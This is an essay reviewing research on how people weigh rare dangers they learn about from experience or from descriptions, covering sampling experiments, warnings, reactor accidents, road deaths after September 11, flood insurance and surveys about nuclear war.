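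Klingebiel and Zhu compared three groups in experiments with 214 students and 299 online workers. One group sampled the gambles, another read a record of somebody else's samples, and the third read the same frequencies as exact probabilities. About a third of the description–experience gap was between the two groups that only read. The rest was between the samplers and the readers of records, but that difference was not statistically reliable by itself.

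A description of the risk of a rare disaster can give a sample, such as "no accidents in 50 years", or state a probability, such as "a 1% chance a year". People may respond to the sample more as they would to their own experience.

*The Experience-Experience Gap*, a 2025 study, offers further evidence that learning from experience may not in itself cause the description–experience gap. It compared two tasks in which people learned from experience. In one, they preferred options with rare high outcomes to options with rare low ones, as people usually do when they read the odds. In the other, where they learned through repeated choices, this preference disappeared or reversed. The researchers suggest that the gap depends on whether people can learn the full range of outcomes, but this part of their analysis was exploratory and needs replication.

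### Memorable extremes

Experience can also make people more cautious. Elliot Ludvig and Marcia Spetch found in 2011 that description and experience lead to different choices even when no outcome is rare. *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* (2026) summarises this research as showing that people who read about gambles take more risks with losses than with gains, while people who learn from experience can do the opposite.

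One explanation is that people recall the best and worst outcomes they have seen more readily than those in between. Someone who recalls the worst loss too easily will avoid the option that caused it. This counteracts the underweighting of rare losses, but only once the person has seen such a loss.

Hertwig and Erev note that once rare events have happened, they often influence people more than they should, and list how long this influence lasts as one of the open questions. They mention evidence that people who grew up when stock returns were low still invested unusually cautiously decades later. Experience may therefore leave most people too little concerned about rare events and the unlucky few too concerned.

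### From small gambles to catastrophes

Losing 32 points in the 2004 experiment cost a student 64 cents. When researchers made the stakes ten times higher, people drew three times as many samples and the gap halved. People can't respond to a possible catastrophe this way, because they can't choose to observe more years. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 45% chance of never happening in an 80-year lifetime. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, that rises to 92%.

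In the laboratory, each person also draws a separate sample, so some students saw the large loss several times. In ordinary life, people who have had such experiences can warn the rest. With a global catastrophe, everyone alive has lived through the same years, so either everyone has seen the event or nobody has, and there is no unlucky minority to balance the average as there is in the experiments. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody could learn from it.

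The sampling arithmetic applies at any probability, but it is much less clear how people weight a very rare event they know about but have never seen. The rare events in the 2004 problems had probabilities from 2.5% to 20%, and a one-in-a-million event is 25,000 times less likely than the rarest of them. The gap grew as events became rarer within the tested range, which suggests that it would still be large at much lower probabilities, but these experiments can't show how large.

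The students who sampled in 2004 also didn't know that a loss of 32 was possible until they saw one. Klingebiel and Zhu cite other studies in which researchers told samplers the possible outcomes in advance, and these found little underweighting, or even overweighting. Because nearly everyone has heard of nuclear war, the 36-point gap is probably a poor guide to how much people underweight it, and a better guide to how much they underweight dangers they haven't heard of.

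Choices about catastrophe often have no safe option. A government runs some risk of war whether it keeps its nuclear weapons or gives them up. In the experiments, the description–experience gap was much smaller when both options were risky. It should be larger when people can accept a known loss to remove a danger, as when they buy insurance or move away from a volcano.

A more basic difficulty is that researchers can measure underweighting only against true odds, which unprecedented events lack. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished such events from those whose probabilities people can calculate, as with dice, or estimate from past cases. Hertwig illustrates estimation from past cases with the Ariane 4 rocket, which failed on three of 116 launches, or about 2.6%. His example of an unprecedented event is the American government's decision to let the bank Lehman Brothers collapse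 in 2008, for which officials had no reasonable set of earlier cases.

*The Future of Decisions From Experience* (Olschewski, Luckman and colleagues, 2023) lists other features of real decisions that the standard experiments leave out. Feedback may take decades, as with climate change. People also learn from the experiences of others, and many of the outcomes they care about, such as pain, are not numbers. Stock market investors seem to like shares with a small chance of a very high return, whereas people who learn by sampling in the laboratory tend to avoid such gambles. Behaviour that is reliable in two-button experiments can therefore reverse when people have several sources of information.

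Hertwig applies the findings to people living around Mount Vesuvius. At least three million live in the area that an eruption destroyed in the Bronze Age, and many have refused to move despite considerable incentives from the regional authorities. Based on the experiments, one would expect this of people who have seen the volcano stay quiet year after year. But the residents have jobs, homes and relatives there, and some may have weighed the danger correctly and decided to stay.

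## Warnings set against long safe experience

The people around Vesuvius have had both years of quiet and dire warnings from volcanologists. If people give too much weight to rare events they read about, the warnings should have made them more cautious than the odds justify. But in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), Elke Weber argued that descriptions of danger often have too little effect. Most people knew of climate change through statistics, which arouse less worry than experience does, so they weren't alarmed enough to act.

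This seems to contradict the gamble experiments and one of Weber's own examples, in which parents refuse a vaccine after reading about seizures. Reading about a danger alarmed those parents, but here it leaves people unmoved.

### Overweighting a risk without worrying about it

Part of the answer is that researchers compare a decision weight with a stated probability, but have no such benchmark for worry. On prospect theory's curve, a homeowner treats a 1% chance of a flood as if it were about 4%, which is four times too high but still small. The homeowner might pay somewhat too much for insurance and never think about floods again.

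People may also ignore a described risk, as many seem to do when they turn down subsidised flood insurance. Weber suggested, as a hypothesis for others to test, that whether people overweight a rare event or ignore it might depend on how dreaded and how unknown the hazard is. People's offers to pay high prices to avoid a small chance of an electric shock are consistent with this, but that line of research has a mixed replication record.

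Attention probably matters too. Weber thought people might overweight rare outcomes because they spend about as long looking at a small slice of a pie chart as at a large one. Participants in a gamble experiment have to look at the chart before they choose, but someone reading a newspaper report about the climate can stop at any time.

The wording of a warning also matters. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman theorize that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. People would therefore picture a hurricane due tomorrow more concretely than coastal flooding in 30 or 50 years. In a study that Weber cites, reports of "mad cow disease" frightened people more than reports that used a scientific name. Warnings may therefore fail more because they are dull than because people read about the danger instead of experiencing it.

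Climate change is also a poor example of a rare event. Scientists describe serious warming as likely, and according to prospect theory, people give likely outcomes too little weight. It isn't clearly a dreaded hazard either. Weber reasoned that gradual warming seems familiar and controllable, since people could always move from Miami to Vancouver, and that only a sudden catastrophe would arouse strong feelings. Weber based this on judgment rather than ratings.

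Weber gave three reasons why climate scientists worry more than the public. Some have seen the effects in the Arctic or on Pacific islands, they have better data, and their training leads them to rely on statistics and models. The last two reasons concern description. Statistics can evidently alarm people who are used to reading them, so it is less clear than Weber suggested that experience causes more worry than description.

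An experiment on carbon taxes also had mixed results. In *Climate Risk Communication*, Dutt and Gonzalez offered people a choice between paying a $6 tax immediately and risking a later tax of $18 or $36. The later tax had a 20% or 80% chance of falling due after 10 or 60 years. Forty-three people read these terms, and 44 learned them by sampling two buttons, waiting one second for each year of delay. Both groups took the risk more often when the later tax was unlikely, but its probability affected the samplers' choices more.

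The size and timing of the tax affected only the readers. Both were worth noticing, because waiting 60 years instead of 10 earned about $10 more in interest. People who sampled seem to have learned about the odds but not about the stakes or the delay. The readers took more risks when the tax was further off, as Weber would expect, though in this experiment the interest gave them a good reason to.

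### Description, experience, both or neither

Hertwig and Wulff use their four states of knowledge to predict how people will respond to a rare harm:

| What people have | Predicted response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | Too much weight | A first-time parent reading about a vaccine |
| Experience only | Usually too little weight, sometimes too much after a bad outcome | A doctor who ignores the statistics |
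| Both | Experience often prevails | A doctor who has also read the statistics |
| Neither | No prediction | Researchers in Wuhan when COVID-19 first appeared |

The predicted effect of a description depends on which risks it includes. A leaflet on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine could mention only the risk of seizures. It could also add that if 10,000 unvaccinated people are exposed to rubella between the 12th and 18th weeks of pregnancy, the virus harms an estimated 320 to 1,800 unborn children. A parent who read the fuller leaflet might overweight the harms of both the vaccine and rubella, so the vaccine would no longer look especially dangerous.

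A warning can conflict with a person's own long record of safe experience. In 2018 the United States had 10.8 cases of syphilis per 100,000 people. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that, if a single contact could transmit the disease, a person would need 6,418 sexual partners to have a 50% chance of infection. Almost everyone who ignores a warning about unprotected sex will therefore see nothing happen for a long time.

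Hertwig and Wulff's most striking example is South Korea. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests and six nuclear tests between 1984 and March 2020. When one missile landed in the sea off North Korea's east coast in 2017, the American journalist Thomas Friedman was staying in Seoul. No sirens sounded, and his hotel's breakfast buffet was packed. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that three decades of tests and threats without an attack had taught South Koreans not to worry. South Koreans responded quickly to COVID-19, however, after the authorities had mishandled a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease.

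This explanation is plausible but hard to check. People who carry on as usual after a missile test may have correctly judged that one more test barely changes the chance of war. The MERS outbreak also gave officials a reason to prepare, so the response to COVID-19 may not have depended on public fear.

Hertwig and Wulff apply Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating whether a run of identical outcomes will continue, to Vesuvius. After n quiet days, the rule puts the chance of another quiet day at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Someone who has lived near the volcano for 20 years has seen about 7,300 quiet days, so the chance of a quiet tomorrow is about 99.99%. But the chance that the next n days, another 20 years, will all be quiet is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about 50%. The resident therefore has good reason to feel safe tonight, but much less to feel safe about the next two decades. The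 rule ignores what geologists know about volcanoes, so it models what a resident might learn from experience alone.

### Warnings before and after fifty choices

In *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) tested whether a warning is less effective for people who have already taken the risk safely. Participants chose 100 times between two buttons. One always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents 99.9% of the time and otherwise lost $15, for an average gain of about 11.5 cents.

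Some participants read about the 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15 before they started. Others read about it after 50 choices, along with a note that it had been true from the beginning. These are the shares of risky choices in the last 50 rounds, when everyone had read the warning:

| Version of the experiment | Early warning | Late warning |
|---|---|---|
| People saw only what their chosen button paid | 44% | 63% |
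| People saw what both buttons paid | 53% | 80% |
| Any $15 loss came at the end | 46% | 71% |

The order should have made no difference to a perfectly rational person. Fifty safe clicks are hardly evidence against the warning, because 95% of people who click the risky button 50 times will avoid the loss. The 19-point difference in the first version could have been due to chance, but the larger differences in the other two were statistically reliable. In the second version, everyone had seen the same outcomes, so the early group's greater caution did not come from seeing fewer of the risky button's good payoffs.

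Habit explains some of the difference, since people tended to repeat their earlier choices. Barron and colleagues estimated that habits from the first 50 rounds accounted for 10% to 30% of the effect and soon faded. The rest came from a more lasting difference in how willing the two groups were to take the risk.

In a fourth experiment, 60 people watched 50 outcomes from each button before they made any choices. The timing of the warning made no reliable difference, and even those who had read it at the start chose the risky button 77% of the time. An early warning seems to work when people have to act on it straight away, but it may do little good if they first watch nothing go wrong.

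It is debatable whether the early group chose better. When Barron and colleagues gave 50 other people a full description of both buttons, only about a quarter of the choices were risky, so the early warning brought people closer to what they would have chosen with full information. However, people who read about a rare loss tend to overweight it, and the risky button paid about 15% more on average, so the late group had higher expected earnings.

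Similar patterns appear outside the laboratory. In 1995 American regulators ordered a prominent warning for cisapride, a stomach drug. Use then fell by 17% among first-time users and rose by 2% among repeat users. But repeat users may have had a better reason to take the drug, because they knew it helped them.

The more familiar people are with a product, the less likely they are to notice, read, recall or obey a warning about it. Conzola, in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, describes this "familiarity effect" as one of the most consistent findings in research on warnings. The effect could also weaken warnings about anything people use daily without harm, including AI systems. But how familiar a product feels is not closely related to how much people have used it, so a history of safe use may not fully explain the effect.

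### Labels that people can check against experience

In *Feedback Produces Divergence From Prospect Theory in Descriptive Choice*, Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer (2008) kept the odds on screen while two groups of people made choices. The group that also saw the outcome of each choice gave small probabilities less weight than the group that did not.

Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011), in *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description*, went further and concluded that people neglect descriptions once they get feedback. They compared people who had only a description, only experience, or both. One problem offered a sure 3 points or an 80% chance of 4, and another offered a sure 3 or a 5% chance of 64. People with both chose almost exactly like those with only experience. Models that learned only from observed outcomes could account for the choices.

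Viúdez, Keating and Arantes (2017), in *The description-experience gap and its relation to instructional control*, got the same result with 104 students in Portugal. To test whether people ignored the odds because percentages are hard to understand, they also told some students how many points each button would give on average over ten or twenty choices. In the first problem, this made no difference to students who also got feedback. The second problem was inconclusive, because with the fuller wording even students who had only the description chose much like those who had only experience.

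But a true label tells people nothing that they won't learn anyway after enough clicks. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience*, pointed out that people could therefore be using the label without any visible effect on their choices. To find out, they gave some of their 172 participants false labels. One button always paid 2 points, and the other paid 5 points either 80% or 20% of the time. These are the shares of risky choices over 100 rounds with feedback:

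| Actual chance of 5 points | No label | True label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 94% | 70% (label says 20%) |
| 20% | 21% | 24% | 40% (label says 80%) |

Experience had more influence than the labels, but people did not ignore the labels. Even in the last 20 rounds, people with the false 80% label took the risk 31% of the time, compared with 21% for those with a true label. This difference remained even though the instructions had told everyone that actual frequencies might differ from the stated ones and that they should judge the buttons by the rewards they received.

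In a follow-up experiment, false labels had no lasting effect when one button was much better than the other. True labels can still help in such cases. In *Instructional control in choice tasks* (Viúdez, Keating and colleagues, 2022), 47 students in Mexico chose between a 40% chance of a point and either a 20% or an 80% chance of one. Those who could read the odds chose the better button more often, though the differences were only just statistically reliable. Both results make sense if people follow a label when it helps them find the better option and abandon it when it costs them money.

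*Better early than never* reports three experiments with 1,037 people, who used both descriptions and experience when they had both. Descriptions influenced them more when they came first, and seeing a rare event while sampling did not affect people who had already read the description. In some other experiments, however, the amount of safe experience before a warning label appeared made no difference to the label's effect.

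Some warnings even increase the behaviour they are meant to prevent. Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Warning* that this can happen when people would not otherwise have thought of the behaviour. The warning draws their attention to something usually rewarding, such as texting while driving, and if harm is unlikely, experience then encourages them to do it more. An experiment on risky clicks supported these predictions, as did two more complex ones on danger zones and misinformation.

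A few dozen clicks are enough to expose a label that falsely promises a reward 80% of the time. Years without a disaster are a much weaker test of a warning about a rare one. People who have learned to trust experience over labels in everyday matters may do the same with dangers they have learned almost nothing about from experience.

### Infection during the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, millions of people saw daily statistics about the disease and eventually had personal experience of it. *How personal experiences shaped risk judgments during COVID-19* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Wagner and Hertwig, 2024) analysed data from more than 15,000 Germans between March 2020 and May 2022. People who had caught the virus consistently rated the risk of infection higher than people who had not. Media coverage also affected these judgments, but less.

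Other people's infections mattered as well, and their influence grew with social distance. That is surprising if experience works mainly through closeness and feeling.

The survey fits the idea that experience has a stronger effect than description, but it can't show that infection changed people's minds. Nurses and bus drivers, for instance, may have been more likely to catch the virus, and they may have been right to think their risk was higher. Infection also became common, so many people experienced the harm. Most people never experience a rare catastrophe, so giving more weight to experience would make them less worried about it.

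### Worry about several dangers at once

Weber was wary of making descriptions more frightening to counter public indifference, because people may have only a limited capacity for worry. More concern about one danger would then leave less for others, an idea known as the finite pool of worry.

The main evidence in Weber's paper comes from farmers in Argentina. James Hansen, Sabine Marx and Weber asked them to plan their crops in two scenarios and to rate from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the weather and climate, the cost of supplies, and crop prices. The second scenario added a forecast of unfavourable weather. Worry about climate rose and worry about politics fell, although the political situation was the same. In both scenarios, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate (correlations of −0.50 and −0.47).

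The negative correlations are interesting because people who worry a lot in general would be expected to rate everything highly. But the farmers rated all four worries together, and may have lowered one rating to show that another had become more important. Weber mentions no comparison group that rated its worries twice without seeing a forecast, so repeating the ratings may also have affected them. Weber's other example is that Americans seemed less concerned about the environment and civil liberties after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. News coverage changed at the same time, and people may have stopped thinking about the environment without using up their capacity to worry about it.

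Even people worried enough to act against a danger may take one step and then stop, when further steps would help. Weber calls this single-action bias. In the early 1990s, farmers who were concerned about global warming typically changed how they farmed, changed how they priced their crops, or lobbied the government, but they hardly ever did more than one of these. Weber attributes this to worry acting as a warning flag, which comes down as soon as people have done something, whether or not it was the most effective thing.

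Hansen, Marx and Weber found a similar pattern among farmers. Those who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) or to have signed up for crop insurance (−0.47). However, a farmer with a large grain store may need insurance less, and money spent on one precaution is not available for another. Weber also cites radiologists, who often stop searching an X-ray after finding one abnormality and miss others. But they may stop because they think they have found the answer, not because they feel less worried. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to measure people's worry before and after the first precaution, and show that a second one was still worth taking.

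## Public reactions to real disasters and attacks

When a rare disaster happens, people's own experience no longer contradicts the warnings. Some people live through the event, and many more hear about it for weeks. Studies of reactor accidents, terrorist attacks and floods have examined how people react and how long their reactions last. Researchers can't assign disasters at random, so their conclusions depend on what they assume would have happened without the disaster.

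### Accidents as signals

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died at the time, and in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) thought the escaped radioactivity was unlikely ever to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant. It also led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and more public opposition to nuclear power. Operators began shutting down and restarting reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

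Slovic, who co-wrote that paper, had already used Three Mile Island in his 1987 *Science* article to argue that death tolls are a poor guide to how much an accident will harm society. He thought the harm depends heavily on the accident's signal potential, which is how far people take it as a warning of further or worse accidents. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because people think they understand trains. But a small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause widespread alarm if people conclude that nobody fully understands or controls the technology.

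That alarm can be reasonable. As a made-up example, suppose someone is 90% sure that engineers understand reactors. If they do, the chance of a serious accident in the next ten years is 1%. If they don't, it is 50%. After an accident, that person should be about 85% sure that engineers don't understand reactors, even if the accident killed nobody. Another train crash would hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk, because people already know roughly how often trains crash. It is hard to say how much of the regulation and opposition that followed the 1979 accident would have come without it.

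Kasperson and colleagues included signals in a broader framework, the social amplification of risk. Scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends pass on information about an accident, and each stresses some parts and leaves out others. People then respond, for example by protesting or avoiding a product, and their responses cause further harm that spreads beyond the people first affected. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, worldwide consumption of the cheese, including cheese from French producers who had nothing to do with the contamination, fell by more than 25%. The same process can reduce concern, as with indoor radon or driving without a seat belt. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged that the framework can't yet predict whether concern will grow or shrink, so almost any public reaction is compatible with it.

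### Ratings before and after Chernobyl

By luck, one researcher was already surveying people about nuclear power when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, had questioned 22 mid-career graduate students in Pittsburgh earlier that month. In late May, 55 other people answered the same questions, including 19 students from the same programme. These are their average ratings of nuclear power, from 1 to 7:

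| Rating | Students before | Students after | Everyone surveyed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 5.36 | 5.84 | 5.96 |
| Severity (how certain a mishap is to be fatal) | 5.52 | 4.84 | 4.71 |
| How poorly the people exposed know the risk | 4.86 | 4.21 | 4.78 |
| Overall risk | 4.00 | 4.36 | 3.92 |

Dread and perceived knowledge rose, while perceived severity fell. McDaniels thought news coverage had made people feel that the risk was better known, and pointed out that officials had documented relatively few deaths by late May. Dread and severity usually go together as parts of the dread factor, but here they moved in opposite directions.

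The evidence is weak, though. The two surveys questioned different groups of students, and if attitudes hadn't changed, chance would still produce a difference this large about 6% of the time for dread and 15% of the time for knowledge. The small size of the shift, only a month after such a disaster, may be more informative. The students already dreaded nuclear power, and McDaniels suggested that Chernobyl may simply have reinforced their attitudes.

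### Road deaths after 11 September 2001

Gerd Gigerenzer uses the term "dread risk" for a rare event that kills many people at once. "Dread-risk event" is clearer because it distinguishes the event from the dread factor, which is a cluster of ratings. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a dread-risk event, but the Three Mile Island accident was not, however much people dreaded nuclear power.

Gigerenzer proposed that the September 11 attacks also killed people indirectly, because Americans who were afraid to fly drove instead and some of them died on the road. His first study, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), covered the last three months of 2001. It estimated about 350 extra road deaths, more than the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes.

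*Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) extended the analysis to 18 months. Airline passenger miles were 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, and still 12% lower in December. Before the attacks, Americans had been driving about 0.9% more than in the previous year. In the 12 months after them, the increase was about 3%, before dropping to 0.5%. The largest increase was on rural interstate highways, which people use for long trips.

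To estimate the extra deaths, Gigerenzer calculated the average number of fatal crashes for each calendar month from 1996 to 2000. He added nine to each monthly average because fatal crashes in 2001 had been slightly above average before the attacks. From October 2001 to September 2002, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that comes to 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 passengers he counted on the four planes. Fatal crashes were above the baseline in all 12 months and then returned to it.

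The timing doesn't fit the explanation perfectly. If most of the victims had been driving instead of flying, extra fatal crashes would probably have been most frequent when long-distance driving had increased most. The increase in driving on rural interstates was largest in the first three months, at 5.2%, and then fell to 3.7% and 2.2%. But extra fatal crashes rose from about 106 a month in the first three months to 132 a month in the next nine.

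Alexander Rothman and colleagues at the University of Minnesota suggested instead that stress had made people drive worse. The Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* reports that they found the rate of road deaths rose only in the Northeast, the region nearest the World Trade Center, where fatal crashes involving drugs or alcohol also rose sharply. The researchers also doubted that Americans had driven unusually far, because driving had grown by an average of about 2.9% a year since 1970.

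Gigerenzer and a colleague later compared all 50 states and Washington, D.C. In the last three months of 2001, people drove an average of 27 miles a month more than a year earlier, while the typical increase in the previous five years was about 10 miles. Driving increased more in states closer to New York, but miles of major highway per inhabitant predicted the increase better. Fear may therefore have changed behaviour most where driving was an easy alternative to flying.

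Road deaths tended to rise more in states where driving increased more (a correlation of 0.42). But deaths per mile driven rose too, by 4.2% on average across the states and by 10.7% in the Northeast, which extra driving alone can't explain. So Rothman's team may have been right about stress, even if they were wrong about the amount of driving. Another analysis, which controlled for weather and road conditions, attributed 327 deaths a month in late 2001 to the response to the attacks, and possibly 2,300 in all. Extra miles could account for only a little over half of the monthly figure.

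A published reply with the same main title as Gigerenzer's first study, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, raises the more basic objection that national totals don't show whether the people who died would otherwise have flown. Assuming that they would is an ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from totals. Deaths rose more among people driving outside their home states, which supports Gigerenzer. But even people who did switch to driving may have done so because new security checks had made flying less convenient, rather than out of fear.

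It seems very likely that more Americans than usual died on the roads that year, and some of them probably died because they had decided not to fly. The figure of 1,595 is best treated as an estimate of all the extra deaths, whatever their cause.

People who drove because they were afraid to fly were probably making a mistake. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that a nonstop flight is about as dangerous as driving 12 miles. By that estimate, a 720-mile drive is about 60 times as dangerous as the flight it replaces, so driving would have been safer only if further attacks had made flying more than about 60 times as dangerous as it was. Travellers in October 2001 couldn't rule out more hijackings, but it would have taken a great many to raise the risk that much.

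People don't always replace one danger with a worse one. In March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. According to *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, Spaniards then avoided trains, but fatal road accidents did not increase. Gigerenzer reports that train travel recovered after two months and highway traffic fell. He suggests this was because Spaniards relied less on cars, had better public transport and had lived with terrorism for decades. Spain did have fewer cars per person, but the other two explanations are hard to test with a single attack.

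### Sudden and gradual deaths

Gigerenzer contrasts the attacks with preventable medical errors, which by one estimate killed 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, yet few people avoided hospitals because of them. But someone who needs surgery has a much better reason to go to hospital than most travellers have to fly. Researchers need to compare hazards that are otherwise alike to find out whether sudden mass death is especially frightening.

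In *The Risks We Dread*, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012) tested how fear changes with the number of deaths. They told people that a disease, a factory accident or an earthquake would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week, and asked how afraid they would be on a scale from 0 to 10. In the first of nine experiments, average fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but about the same for 1,000 as for 100. When the researchers asked other people how many deaths would make them as frightened as possible, the median answer was 100.

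Galesic and Garcia-Retamero think people are most sensitive to losses about the size of their social circle, because early humans might not have survived losing everyone they knew. The median circle in one of their samples had 77 people, but the size of a person's own circle barely correlated (0.11) with the number of deaths that frightened that person most. Each participant also saw only one death toll, so someone told about 100 deaths had no reason to save the top of the scale for 1,000. But people rated a loss of 1,000 euros higher than a loss of 100, which suggests that they weren't simply ignoring the difference between the numbers.

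All the deaths in these experiments happened within a week, so the results don't show whether people fear sudden deaths more than gradual ones. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, used computer simulations, not human participants, to compare how sudden and gradual deaths affect populations. They argued that people are rational to fear sudden mass death more, because it does more damage to a population than the same number of deaths spread over time.

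The simplest example has 40 people, ten in each of four age groups. At every step the oldest die, everyone else moves up a group, and each young adult has one child. If a disaster kills five young adults at the first step, the population falls to 35 and then to 30, because the dead have no children. If a disease kills one young adult at each of the first five steps, the population also falls to 30, but takes six steps to get there. Added up over all the steps, the disaster causes a loss of 20 more person-years than the disease. Larger simulations, including one based on the American population in 2010, gave similar results, especially when the victims were young.

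This result depends on when the disaster happens, because the disaster kills all its victims at the first step, while most of the disease's victims live longer. If the disaster struck at the third step, midway through the disease, the two would remove exactly the same number of person-years. The example therefore shows that early deaths remove more person-years than later ones, but it doesn't show that sudden deaths remove more than gradual ones.

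Another argument for fearing sudden losses is that a small group may need a minimum number of members to survive. A band of 50 hunter-gatherers that loses 30 people in a day might collapse, whereas one that loses 30 over a generation has time to replace them. This argument makes most sense for disasters that could destroy a whole community, so it doesn't help someone in a country of nearly 300 million decide whether to fly or drive.

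### Flood insurance after a flood

Flood insurance provides better evidence of how long a reaction lasts. American homeowners decide every year whether to buy or renew it, and its price, set by the federal government, doesn't go up after a flood. Gallagher (2014) found in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* that the number of people with insurance jumps after a flood and then gradually returns to its earlier level.

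Gallagher used records of flood insurance and of 643 large floods between 1990 and 2007. Compared with the year before a flood, the number of policies per person in flooded communities was 8% higher in the year of the flood and 9% higher a year later. The increase then shrank, and after nine years it was too small to distinguish from zero. When another flood hit the same community, the pattern repeated.

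Most communities have decades of flood records, so one more flood should not change most people's estimates much. If a town has had five floods in 50 years, a sixth the following year raises its average rate only from 10% a year to about 12%. Someone who remembers only the last ten years, when there were no floods, would raise their estimate from zero to about 10%, then return to zero after forgetting the flood. Gallagher found that a model in which people give less weight to older floods fitted the insurance data better than one in which they use the full record.

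Homeowners can look up their flood risk on detailed official maps, but Gallagher notes that they seem less able to take account of floods from many years ago. He contrasts this with earlier research on a cancer cluster, in which all the cases occurred within three years and people's reactions were consistent with using all the available information.

Insurance could have declined without anyone forgetting the flood, because people who went through it may have moved away and newcomers may never have heard about it. Gallagher couldn't follow individual households, and his evidence on this is mixed. Insurance fell back faster in communities with growing populations, but counties that attracted many newcomers didn't differ reliably from those that attracted few.

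The initial jump also has more than one possible explanation. Some people who accept federal disaster aid have to buy flood insurance, so not every new policy reflects greater worry. That rule can't explain why insurance also increased in unflooded communities that shared a local television market with a flooded one. The increase there was about a third as large and lasted six years. Being close to the flood made little difference once Gallagher accounted for television markets, which suggests that people were reacting to the news. They reacted just as strongly when the flooded community had a very different flood history from their own.

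Economists generally think too few Americans have flood insurance, so the jump in purchases after a flood may be a correction rather than an overreaction. However, most homeowners pay premiums 30% to 40% higher than their expected damage. That can still be worth it for someone who couldn't afford to rebuild a house, but the price makes it harder to say how many people should buy insurance.

### Why the same event can lead to overreaction and neglect

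People who judge danger by recent events can overreact to a disaster and later become complacent without changing how they estimate risk. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and people estimate that chance from the last ten years. About 90% of the time, those years will include no disaster, and people will put the chance at zero. In the ten years after a disaster, they will put it at 10% or more, at least ten times the true figure. Their estimates will still be right on average over the centuries.

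The flood data fit this explanation better than the road deaths do. A few dry years add little evidence about a flood risk that officials have tracked for decades, so they are a poor reason to drop insurance. A year without another hijacking, along with stricter airport security, was a much better reason to start flying again. Fear may also have faded, but traffic figures can't separate that from a sensible change of mind.

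Recency is harder to study in real events than in the sampling experiments, where researchers knew which outcomes each person had seen and in what order. After a real disaster, memories fade, news coverage declines, residents move and governments take precautions, all at about the same time. The insurance records can show that people's behaviour depends on how long ago the last flood was, but not how much each of these changes contributed.

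How long a reaction lasts also depends on what people have to do to keep it going. A homeowner has to pay for flood insurance every year, while a safety rule passed after a reactor accident stays in force until someone changes it. Gallagher suggests that multi-year or automatically renewed policies would probably leave homeowners better off, because people would stay insured after they stopped thinking about the flood.

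## Surveys of how people imagined nuclear war

Gallagher could track flood insurance before and after hundreds of floods. No one can make a similar comparison for nuclear war, because the only two nuclear attacks came in August 1945, just before the first opinion surveys about the bomb. Almost everyone since then has known nuclear war from descriptions, although these can draw on what happened at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

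*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly surveys of American adults. Several of the main ones appeared in a journal issue that opens with *Images of Nuclear War* (Fiske, Fischhoff and Milburn, 1983). Many of the others were unpublished conference papers, so the review is more reliable for the general pattern than for exact figures.

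### Images of ruined cities

In a telephone survey in Pittsburgh in the early 1980s, people described ruined buildings and barren land more than human suffering. Their answers contained about twice as much abstract as concrete content. One person said, "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up." Some did mention screaming, charred bodies or the deaths of relatives. A 1954 survey had found similar images. Hiroshima survivors, by contrast, talk almost entirely about what happened to people.

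Fiske thought the surveys were a better guide to how the general public imagined nuclear war than therapists' reports were. People may not describe vivid images to a stranger on the telephone, and some therapists reported that their patients had very vivid ones. But people who choose a therapist known for peace activism are not typical of the public.

Expectations of survival changed more than the images did. The share of Americans who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% by 1983. In the early 1950s, 68% thought the military would protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage. People at that time talked about the aftermath, including panic, food shortages and broken transport, but thirty years later most did not expect to live to see it.

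### One chance in three

People in the Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, on average. The average in a Chicago survey was one in two. In a 1983 Gallup poll, about half of Americans called a nuclear war in the next ten years fairly or very unlikely.

Fiske pointed out that people who put the chance of nuclear war at one in three, and expect to die if it happens, are giving themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying that way. Someone whose doctor gave them the same chance of dying of cancer would probably be very upset. Yet most people said they worried little about nuclear war.

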